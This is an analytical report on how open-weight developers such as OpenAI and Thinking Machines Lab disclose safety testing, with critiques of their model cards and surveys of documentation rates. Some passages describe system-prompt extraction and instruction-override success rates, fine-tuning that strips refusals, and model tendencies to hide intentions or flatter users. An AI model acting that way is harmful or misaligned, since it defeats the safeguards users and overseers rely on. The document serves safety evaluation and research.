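OpenAI ran its capability benchmarks at high reasoning effort with the default system prompt. It does not give either setting for the refusal tests, so a researcher repeating them would have to guess which of three effort levels it used. The card also does not give the number of prompts in each category, the model that graded the replies, or the wording of the policies that the grader applied. OpenAI names a grading model for only one test, a set of long questions about biological threats. For that test, it used a version of its o1-preview model that predates safety mitigations, and checked the model's grades against those of a biosecurity expert. With only the card, a researcher can check the refusal results using her own prompts but cannot rerun OpenAI's tests exactly.

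Some of the details OpenAI does give are inconsistent or unclear. In the main text, it describes a virology test with 350 questions, but in an appendix it says it ran the final version, which has 322. It attributes one cybersecurity result to the "launch candidate" for gpt-oss-120b without saying whether those weights are identical to the published ones. It also names ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as the system that edits the files in a coding test, probably because it reused a sentence from an earlier document. These slips don't cast much doubt on the results, but someone repeating the tests has to guess what OpenAI did.

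Identifying the tested checkpoint is a larger problem for Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab published the weights in a 16-bit format and in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, but does not say which it tested. The 16-bit version needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory, which takes sixteen Nvidia H200 processors, while the 4-bit version runs on eight. Researchers with modest budgets will probably use the 4-bit version, and the experiments by Kadadekar and Kaya on smaller models give them reason to question whether the published safety scores apply to it.

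Thinking Machines Lab's own figures also changed between its two cards. In the first, Inkling scored 74.1% on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use. In the second, about two weeks later, it scored 78.8% on the public items and 76.0% on all items. The company does not explain the change. Inkling's three safety scores stayed the same.

### Missing error bars

OpenAI says that both gpt-oss models tend to "significantly outperform" o4-mini, one of its hosted models, on the Production Benchmarks. gpt-oss-120b scored higher than o4-mini in nine of eleven categories, the same in one and lower in one. gpt-oss-20b scored higher in seven and lower in four, though three of the four gaps are half a percentage point or less. Without error bars or the number of prompts, readers cannot tell which differences are larger than chance would produce.

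For harassment and threats, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.832 and o4-mini 0.695. Under the formula for independent samples, about 75 prompts per model would make that gap two standard errors wide, so it is probably real if the test was of any reasonable size. For violent illicit requests, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.817 and o4-mini 0.845, a gap that would need about 1,400 prompts per model to reach two standard errors.

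In its commentary on this last category, OpenAI says that gpt-oss-20b did worse than o4-mini, but does not mention that gpt-oss-120b did too. OpenAI may have considered the smaller gap to be noise, but readers cannot judge whether it was without knowing the number of prompts.

### Biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI assesses severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, which sets a "High" threshold in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI reports that the default gpt-oss-120b stayed below the indicative thresholds in all three. It also tested unreleased fine-tuned versions of the model in the first two categories, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that these did not reach High either. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes these versions in more detail.

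The biology results are mixed. On the virology questions, every model beat the average human score of 40%. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The models did worse when they had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures without a list of possible answers. On 108 questions adapted from the public dataset ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert score of 42%. On TroubleshootingBench, a new set with three questions on each of 52 unpublished procedures, none reached the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4%.

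OpenAI's conclusion about biology depends on how much weight the troubleshooting tests deserve. An outside reviewer recommended removing ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test provided the same safety signal. Removing it would not have changed the overall pattern, since the models also fell short on TroubleshootingBench. But readers who think attackers mainly lack knowledge and could get practical help elsewhere will find the results less reassuring than OpenAI did.

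For cybersecurity, OpenAI used more than 100 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a program or system to find a hidden string. The model tried each challenge 16 times, and OpenAI reports pass@12, the probability that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model can score high on this measure even if it usually fails. Under the usual way of estimating pass@12, a model that succeeds once in 16 attempts scores 75% on that challenge, because a random choice of 12 attempts includes the successful one 75% of the time. Pass@12 suits a risk assessment because an attacker can keep trying, but a researcher who makes only one attempt per challenge should expect much lower scores.

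In a harder test, models had to carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI built five scenarios and ran 30 trials of each evaluation, and no model solved any scenario, even with hints. Thirty failures do not rule out a modest success rate. A model that succeeds in 9% of attempts has about a 1 in 17 chance of failing 30 times in a row, and about a 2 in 3 chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI cautions that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or prompting could reveal more ability.

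Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling for dangerous capabilities but gives no scores for these tests in its model card. For cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it used internal tests, outside testers and versions of the model with refusals suppressed. For loss of control, it looked at the model's ability to act independently, deceive strategically and commit sabotage, and found the model "materially below frontier capabilities". The card does not show which tests support this judgement or how large the gap was.

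### A moving baseline

Both companies argued that releasing their weights would add little to the danger from models already available for download. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally performed better than R1-0528, which had no such fine-tuning, and worse than OpenAI's hosted o3. Partway through the assessment, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI then made its own comparisons and found the new models competitive with its fine-tuned version.

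OpenAI's conclusion therefore rests largely on comparisons that SecureBio did not make. On the long questions about biological threats, OpenAI's models could browse the web, while DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 could not and had no adversarial fine-tuning. These unequal conditions strengthen OpenAI's case, because the other models would probably have done better with the same advantages. However, OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to stop the other models from refusing, and such prompts may also change the quality of their answers.

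Even a careful comparison with existing models can miss a gradual increase in danger, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If five developers in a row publish models that are each slightly more dangerous than the last, all five can truthfully report no significant advance, even though the fifth model may be much more dangerous than the original baseline. Absolute thresholds such as OpenAI's "High" guard against this if the developer states them and reports results against them.

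Thinking Machines Lab partly accepts this objection. Its essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Even so, it set out to determine whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

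### How Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling

The essay covers much that the model card omits. Thinking Machines Lab assessed both Inkling models with its own tests, outside testing and a fine-tuning study designed to bring out their worst-case capabilities.

Thinking Machines Lab's internal tests had three parts. The first measured what the models know about weapons and offensive cybersecurity, and whether they can use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of misuse, including direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model uses tools. For the third, the company wrote pairs of similar-looking prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and presented them as text, images and audio in 17 languages. A model that refuses because of alarming words alone will do badly on these pairs, since it will also refuse the harmless prompts. The company describes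 the results of all three parts as in line with those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations received early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model's behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to obtain dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks.
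- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded from these results that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Its general policy is to consider both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and to widen access in stages as evidence accumulates. These stages might include access through a monitored interface, fine-tuning on the company's servers, or early access for people who defend computer systems. The company argues that holding a model back can be temporary, since a model that is too risky today may become less risky once defenders have prepared.

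Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that Thinking Machines Lab was previewing Inkling-Small and would release its weights after testing. The company released them fifteen days later. The safety section of Inkling-Small's model card repeats that of Inkling's almost word for word, with the model's name changed. But Inkling-Small scored 71.6% on adversarial FORTRESS, 6.4 points below Inkling, and Thinking Machines Lab does not comment on the difference. A reader who compared only the text of the two cards would conclude that the models were equally safe.

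Thinking Machines Lab describes only one weakness, which is that both models sometimes comply with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play. It does not say how often this happens. It recommends that anyone who builds a product on the models add separate input and output filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and says that these are compatible with the models. It does not report scores with and without such a filter, which would have shown how much protection the filter adds.

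Inkling's training data may also have contributed to this weakness. According to Axios, Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. The company's card discloses only that some training data was "synthetically generated or augmented", without naming the models that generated it. Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1% on adversarial FORTRESS, well below Inkling. Researchers cannot tell from the card whether Kimi K2.5's data influenced how Inkling handles harmful requests or whether Thinking Machines Lab used it only for unrelated skills such as mathematics.

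OpenAI does not say how much training data its biosecurity filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that model cards often omit this figure, which makes filtering methods hard to compare. The paper also cites a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, although other researchers have used filtering to greatly reduce models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

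### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review its fine-tuning method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on finding faults in laboratory procedures, created a new test of that skill from unpublished material, and separated failures caused by refusals from other failures.

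OpenAI also explains why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations. These included dropping ProtocolQA and keeping the models' best result from several attempts at every test. OpenAI expected little gain from repeating every test, so it used repeated attempts only in part.

The third recommendation was to measure how well an attacker could do by using a closed model for most of a task and turning to the open model only when the closed one refuses. An open model could add risk this way even if it is weaker than the best closed ones. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refuse the harmless substitute tasks in its tests, so the measurement would show little. That is a reasonable objection to using those tasks, but it leaves open how much an attacker could gain from the combination on harmful ones. OpenAI does not describe the eight less urgent recommendations that it did not act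 on.

METR (2025) examined only how OpenAI had tested whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Other researchers benefit from the review but cannot repeat it, because it relied on details of the fine-tuning datasets that OpenAI has not made public.

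The same is true of the four organisations that tested Inkling. A researcher who knows their names can ask them what they did or look for their own reports. The model card mentions outside testing without naming the testers, so someone with only the card could not do even that.

### Unfavourable results

OpenAI reports several unfavorable results for gpt-oss. The most important for people who build products concern conflicting instructions. In one test, a system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user message tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The user message succeeded 22% of the time against gpt-oss-120b and 36% against gpt-oss-20b, compared with 8% against o4-mini. Users also extracted the system prompt from gpt-oss-120b in 17% of attempts, compared with under 1% for o4-mini.

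OpenAI concludes from these figures that the gpt-oss models resist known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but that instructions in the system message may offer less protection against new ones. It says it does not know why and calls for more research. It also points out that people can fine-tune the models to resist jailbreaks they encounter, because they have the weights.

Both models also make many false statements when they cannot search the web. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% incorrectly, slightly more than o4-mini's 75%, and gpt-oss-20b answered 91% incorrectly. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini was wider on questions about people, where gpt-oss-120b answered 49% incorrectly and o4-mini 36%. OpenAI expected these results because smaller models know less about the world.

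OpenAI also says that during training it chose not to reward or penalise the content of the models' written reasoning, because its earlier research suggested that a model under such pressure can learn to hide its intentions and still misbehave. As a result, the reasoning may contain false or offensive material, and OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered. This is one of the most useful statements in the card for safety researchers, because it gives them some grounds for treating the reasoning as evidence of how the model reached its answer, and they could not have learned it from the weights.

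### Tests not reported and tests not done

In the week DeepSeek released V3.2, Shakeel Hashim criticised the company in *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. He found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. He wrote that DeepSeek did not appear to have run any, but acknowledged that it might have done so without sharing the results, and that outsiders had no way to know.

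Hashim did not think V3.2 was likely to be dangerous, but he objected that some later model will be, and that a developer who does not test cannot know when that happens. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate. Hashim's argument is strong because it holds even if V3.2 is safe, but it assumes that DeepSeek did not run tests, which the lack of a report does not establish.

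By the end of the article, Hashim refers to DeepSeek's "apparent negligence" and says the case strengthens arguments for restricting exports of AI chips to China. These conclusions depend on the stronger claim that DeepSeek did not test. The weaker claim, that DeepSeek published nothing about testing, supports a different complaint. People who build on V3.2 have no developer's results to compare with their own and cannot tell whether DeepSeek knew about any dangerous behaviour they find.

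The same caution applies to gaps in the American cards. Thinking Machines Lab says that it tested Inkling's knowledge of weapons, but its card omits the scores. OpenAI gives no error bars for its refusal scores, but it may well have calculated them. Later scores from other companies don't show what a developer tested either. Thinking Machines Lab lists a score of 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on adversarial FORTRESS, but readers can't tell from this whether DeepSeek had measured the weakness and accepted it or had never looked for it.

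## How common are safety disclosures?

Almost every widely used open-weight model has a model card, but estimates of how many cards contain safety information range from about 2% to 75%. The estimates differ because researchers sampled different models and defined disclosure differently. In one survey a single word such as "bias" was enough, while in another the card needed a completed section on risks. None of the research teams counted how many developers give the details needed to repeat a safety test, such as the system prompt, the test items and the grader.

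### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 425 (85.0%) had a stated licence. The researchers found "safety-specific fields" for 376 models (75.2%) and an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses, for 106 (21.2%).

To find safety content, Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words from a list based on twelve risk categories published by NIST, the US standards agency. The most common category was information security, with at least one matching word for 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers with 256 and harmful bias with 183. Chae and colleagues do not define safety-specific fields separately, so the figure of 75.2% is probably the share of models with at least one word from the list.

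The number of matches depended more on who had made the model than on how many people used it. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many of the words, while Alibaba's Qwen cards tended to contain few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of matches (R² below 0.01) under each of the several curves the researchers fitted.

The top 500 are a tiny fraction of the models on Hugging Face, so any comparison among them is between popular models and extremely popular ones. Across the whole platform, heavily used models could still have much better documentation than obscure ones.

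The 500 models also represent far fewer than 500 separate decisions about what to disclose, because a developer can reuse one card for many models, as Thinking Machines Lab largely did for the safety section of Inkling-Small. Qwen models make up 96 of the 500 (19.2%). Alibaba published a usage policy for Qwen in 2025, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. If Alibaba linked to the policy from every Qwen card, the share of models with a use policy would rise from 21.2% to 40.4%.

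A use policy can affect whether researchers feel free to run tests, though it contains no test results itself. Casper and colleagues write that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer "safe harbors", which are promises not to take legal action against good-faith safety research, and that some impose terms that obstruct such research. A rise in the share of models with use policies would therefore not always help safety researchers.

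### What a keyword count can show

Parts of the word list are very broad. Any word that begins with "capabilit" counts as coverage of CBRN dangers, and "capabilities" also counts as coverage of information security. These were the two most common categories, and the word "capabilities", which developers constantly use to advertise their models, could alone place a card in both. "Environment" counts as coverage of environmental impacts, even in instructions for setting up a Python environment. "Synthetic" counts as coverage of obscene or abusive content, although developers often use it to describe training data. The list also includes "bias", which is the technical name for a type of parameter in a neural network.

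The sentence "The model has strong coding capabilities and can interact with its environment" would match four of the twelve categories, although it is not about safety. "The model refused 95% of jailbreak prompts in a red-team test" would match none, because the list does not include "refuse", "jailbreak", "red team" or even "safety".

Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", that don't explain how the developer tested the model, which failures it saw or what kinds of attack weaken the safeguards. They do not say how many of the 500 cards have this problem. If their software looked only for whole words, this disclaimer would not match, because the list contains "harm" but not "harmful".

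A keyword count is more informative when it finds no matches, because a model card that discusses risks at any length will almost certainly include "bias", "privacy", "security" or "harm". So if 75.2% is the share of models with at least one match, the other 124, about a quarter of the most popular models, probably have little or no safety information in their cards. The cards of the 376 models with a match could contain anything from a stray keyword to a full set of results.

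Comparisons between developers are also uncertain because longer cards contain more matches. Meta and Google may have higher counts partly because they write longer cards. Dividing matches by card length would help, but someone would still have to read a sample of the cards to learn how many matches concern safety.

### The wider platform

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), applied a stricter test to a much larger sample. Hugging Face hosted 700,072 model repositories when they collected data in June 2024. They removed gated models, whose files are not open to everyone, and models that were not ready for use, which left 456,545. They then used a Hugging Face tool that checks whether the author has filled in particular sections of the model card.

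About 15.9% of the models had some form of evaluation in their documentation, and 2.2% had information on risks or limitations. Only about 0.1% had both, along with a figure for carbon emissions. The 15.9% counts any measurement of performance, so it is a poor guide to how many models reported safety tests. Models in the 2.2% may not have reported one either, since an author can fill in the risk section with a general warning.

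Some software creates model cards automatically and fills their sections with text such as "More information needed", which a simple search for headings would count as documentation. After removing such text, Chakraborti and colleagues found risk documentation much less often than Liang and colleagues had found it in their 2024 survey of 32,111 model cards. For this comparison, they calculated their rate only among models with cards, so models without cards do not explain the gap.

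The 2.2% figure describes the models people upload, which are very different from the models people use. Individuals contributed 87.57% of the 456,545 models, and only 5.46% of the models had been used in an application on the platform. Many were probably small experiments that safety researchers would not choose to study. Leaving out gated models may also have removed some well-documented releases from large companies.

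Chakraborti and colleagues also looked for factors that predict whether an author documents risks. This analysis required models with a known size and published training data, which reduced the sample to 7,092. (The abstract gives 7,902, apparently because two digits were swapped; the body describes 7,093 models and the removal of one outlier.) Of the 7,092 models, 23.19% had an evaluation and 7.86% had information on risks. The requirement for published training data excludes many of the best-known open-weight models, including any released on the same terms as gpt-oss.

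Authors who reported an evaluation were also more likely to document risks. Using logistic regression to adjust for other differences between the models, the researchers found that the odds of risk documentation were 149.2% higher, or about 2.5 times as high, when an evaluation was reported. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 6% of models without an evaluation had risk documentation, about 14% of otherwise similar models with an evaluation would have it, so most would still lack it.

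The researchers found the opposite pattern when they compared models by score. Of the 7,092 models, 789 took part in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking based on average scores in six tests of general ability and truthfulness. About 8.7% of those 789 models had risk documentation. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53.4% lower odds of documenting risks. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition for high scores can make developers less accountable.

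The evidence for this is weak. Only about 69 of the 789 models had risk documentation, and the regression has 24 predictors. That is fewer than three documented models per predictor, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. The result also does not show that the ranking changed anyone's behaviour, since people who enter mainly to win may have had little interest in documentation from the start.

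In the larger sample, models with more "likes" from users more often had risk documentation, although this result was significant only after the researchers transformed the data. The number of applications built on a model made no clear difference. These findings are compatible with those of Chae and colleagues, who measured downloads rather than likes and looked only at already popular models.

### Reports from ten leading developers

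Casper and colleagues examined technical reports as well as model cards. They started with the ten organisations that had the most downloads on Hugging Face by 15 October 2025, among those that had released a general-purpose text model that year. From each organisation they took the most popular model, together with any others that shared its documentation. They then looked for five kinds of safeguard:

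- curating training data for safety, for example by removing dangerous material
- tamper-resistant training, which aims to make safeguards harder to remove
- tampering evaluations
- staged deployment, in which a developer widens access gradually before releasing the weights
- provenance methods, which help people identify a model and trace its modified copies

The researchers recorded how much each developer wrote about each safeguard: nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. Six of the ten developers mentioned safety-related data curation. IBM gave it a section in the documentation for Granite 3.3. OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE Deep and LLaDA-8B, from the research group GSAI-ML, did not mention it.

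Casper and colleagues looked for disclosures of five safeguards across ten model families and found seven out of a possible 50. OpenAI was the only developer to report a tampering evaluation, which it described in a separate paper. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance methods.

They warn that their table is "not intended to be a scorecard". It records how much a developer wrote, not whether the safeguard worked, and "no mention" does not mean that the developer did nothing. IBM's section may describe a weaker method than OpenAI's paragraph. Some of the paragraphs describe later safety training rather than the removal of harmful documents from the original training data. Fewer than six developers may therefore have reported filtering that could stop a model from learning dangerous material.

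Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who don't report these techniques may not use them, may use them without saying so, or may be waiting for better methods. The last explanation fits tamper-resistant training well. In tests by other researchers, the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training, so developers had little success to report. Waiting for better methods explains missing tampering evaluations less well, because OpenAI had shown that a developer could carry one out before release.

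The survey leaves out ordinary refusal training, standard safety tests and separate filter models such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, because these are not specific to open-weight models. The table therefore does not show how many of the ten developers published a refusal rate. It also predates some relevant disclosures, such as the July 2026 essay on Inkling in which Thinking Machines Lab described staged access.

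The same table also lists six image and video generators, which Casper and colleagues chose because other researchers had linked such models to deepfakes. Only the developers of FLUX and Wan mentioned safety-related data curation, in one to three sentences each, and no developer mentioned any of the other four safeguards. Disclosure was thus even rarer than for the language models, although people were already known to be misusing the generators.

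### Grades for companies

A developer's reputation for safety is a poor guide to what it discloses about its open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who assigned the grades and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

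The index's risk assessment area is the closest to safety testing. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly companies describe their methods for bringing out those capabilities, trials with human participants, outside testing, independent review and rewards for finding flaws. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu AI (listed as Z.ai), which are best known for open-weight models, all received an F. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-.

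Mistral is French and the other three are Chinese, so the low grades are not limited to one country. But four companies are too few to show that releasing weights makes a developer less likely to test or report. The companies with the highest grades also have large businesses built on hosted models, and may simply have more money for safety work.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor safety practice from poor disclosure, because it depends mainly on what companies publish. It also sent the companies a survey, but only Zhipu AI replied among the four open-weight companies, so the reviewers had less evidence about the other three. The institute gave the reviewers an account of Chinese regulation, since they might otherwise have judged Chinese companies by the American and European custom of publishing voluntary safety policies.

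A company's grade may also provide little information about its open-weight models, because the risk assessment area covers each company's current flagship model. Google DeepMind's C+ therefore does not apply to Gemma 3. Casper and colleagues found that Gemma 3's documentation contains only one to three sentences about safety-related data curation and no tampering evaluation. The company's grade could lead a researcher to expect much more information than the documentation contains.

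The index also grades companies on information sharing, where Alibaba and Zhipu AI received a D and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. A company could publish every setting of its safety tests and still do badly in this area, because only two of the ten indicators concern technical documentation: whether the company publishes its products' system prompts and whether it explains how it intends its models to behave. Others include the company's position on AI regulation and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

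The Future of Life Institute lists several related projects, including Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which had editions in October 2023 and May 2024. Because that index focuses on transparency, its purpose is closer to what a researcher needs than that of a grade for a company's overall approach to safety.

### Why the percentages differ

The results depend on what the researchers treated as one unit, which units they chose and what they accepted as a disclosure.

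| Survey | Unit and sample | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields, probably any word from the list | 75.2% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, full sample | 456,545 usable models, June 2024 | Risk section with real text | 2.2% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, smaller sample | 7,092 models with known size and published training data | Risk section with real text | 7.86% |
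| Casper and colleagues | 10 language-model families, October 2025 | Any mention of safety-related data curation | 6 of 10 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, June 2026 | Experts' judgement of risk assessment | Grades from C+ to F |

The percentage that disclose safety information can depend on whether a survey counts developers, model families or individual models. Suppose nine developers each release one model with a safety disclosure, and a tenth releases twenty models with none. Then 90% of the developers disclose, but only 31% of the models have a disclosure. Qwen makes up a tenth of the language-model families in the survey by Casper and colleagues, but nearly a fifth of the models in the survey by Chae and colleagues.

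The gap between 75.2% and 2.2% has two main causes. Chae and colleagues looked at the most popular models and accepted isolated words, while Chakraborti and colleagues looked at nearly all models and required a completed section. Neither team applied its test to the other's sample, so their figures do not show how much each cause contributes. They also do not show whether documentation improved between June 2024 and January 2026, since a change in method could produce the same difference.

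A safety researcher would set a stricter standard than any of these criteria. To be useful, a card would have to give a result for a named checkpoint and enough settings to repeat the test. Even among the most popular open-weight models, the share that meets this standard is probably well below 75%. OpenAI's gpt-oss card, one of the fullest, does not meet it for refusal tests.

How much safety information researchers find for a model can also depend on which documents they read. Casper and colleagues found more about tampering for gpt-oss than for any other family because they included OpenAI's separate paper. Researchers who searched only the short model card on Hugging Face would miss both that paper and the PDF in which OpenAI reports its safety tests.

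## Do the documents cover models that users have modified?

Most model cards and technical reports describe only the checkpoint that the developer released. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, after which the published refusal rate no longer applies. OpenAI's study of dangerous versions of gpt-oss, which it made itself, is a rare exception.

### A refusal rate describes one set of weights

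Fine-tuning can change whether a model refuses a request without changing much of what it knows. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research in which a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing were enough to remove a model's safety training. A model that passed its developer's tests can therefore have many modified copies that would fail them, and nobody has to test these copies before people use them.

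Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one expert team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people who only have the skill to download and run it. Zhipu AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly.

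A developer can publish an external filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Such filters help a business that wants to protect its customers, but they don't stop a user who wants a harmful reply.

The developer of a hosted model can also correct mistakes after release. In 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

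Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that tests based only on prompts and replies cannot fully assess the realistic risks of open-weight models. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, which a tampering evaluation is meant to find out.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* examines how capable a determined attacker could make gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity, and whether the result would exceed what attackers could already get elsewhere. It assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement because it thought gpt-oss was far from the "High" threshold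 and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while largely preserving its general abilities. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on cybersecurity tasks with a command line.

A model that refuses to answer can appear to know nothing useful. On Gryphon Free Response, a set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

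Fine-tuning helped less in tests where refusals were not the obstacle, such as troubleshooting. Letting several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with its own hosted model o3, using a version of o3 that rarely refuses. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge and did worse on the other three biology tests. Its results against three open-weight models were mixed:

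- On practical knowledge, it was about level with Kimi K2.
- On ProtocolQA, it was slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528.
- On Gryphon Free Response, it was within the margin of error of all three.
- On TroubleshootingBench, it was significantly ahead of all three, as was gpt-oss before the extra training.

The TroubleshootingBench results are the weakest point in OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities of open models. On this test, gpt-oss had its clearest lead, though it still scored below the expert threshold. The questions are unpublished, so the models are less likely to have seen the answers.

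DeepSeek R1 had no web browser in these comparisons, so the researchers estimated what it could do with one by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted product apparently built on R1. This is an imperfect substitute because outsiders do not know exactly what Perplexity changed.

The paper also reports that OpenAI had cut the amount of training text from several biology datasets roughly in half, which the model card does not mention. To find out whether this had made gpt-oss weaker in biology, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, which had no such reduction, after training both models not to refuse. The two had similar general abilities and did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. OpenAI suggests that attackers might therefore gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text. It did not test this, and elsewhere in the paper it lists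 such training as a possible way to improve the model's performance.

### Cybersecurity

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 cybersecurity capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on a separate professional set. Its score rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model did better than o3.

OpenAI offers several explanations. The released model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse the web in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Other ways of improving its performance added no more than four percentage points.

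Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at a professional challenge to have a 75% chance of solving it. That may be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but an attacker who fails hundreds of times against a live system is likely to be noticed.

These results show what one skilled team achieved. Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract from a model, but that bound holds only if no later attacker finds a better method. OpenAI lists several reasons why one might, including its small training sets and simple scaffolds.

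OpenAI says the findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The company judged how risky the release was through a wider process, outside the paper, that also considered likely attackers and available safeguards.

### What other researchers could repeat

Outsiders could run a similar study to OpenAI's but could not reproduce it exactly. They have the released weights, a general description of the training and some of the same data, including public biology questions and hacking challenges. However, OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned models or detailed training settings, and it also used internal biology datasets, its own training software and data from its Deep Research product.

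Another obstacle is that OpenAI started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss. It warns that the paper's figures are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the released version. Another team that got a different result from the released weights could not tell whether the checkpoint, the data or the training method was responsible.

The two documents also report some results differently. SecureBio and OpenAI ran four outside biology tests, on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The paper says gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on these tests, while the model card says it generally did worse. The paper also says that no model succeeded on the simulated networks "unless they were given hints", whereas the card reports no successes even with hints. The differences are small and do not overturn OpenAI's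 conclusions, but a researcher checking her own results would not know which account to use.

OpenAI had a good reason to withhold some details of its study, because attackers could use complete instructions for repeating it to make the model more dangerous. It decided that the benefits of publishing a general description outweighed the risks, and METR saw further details for its review.

### The safety gap in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

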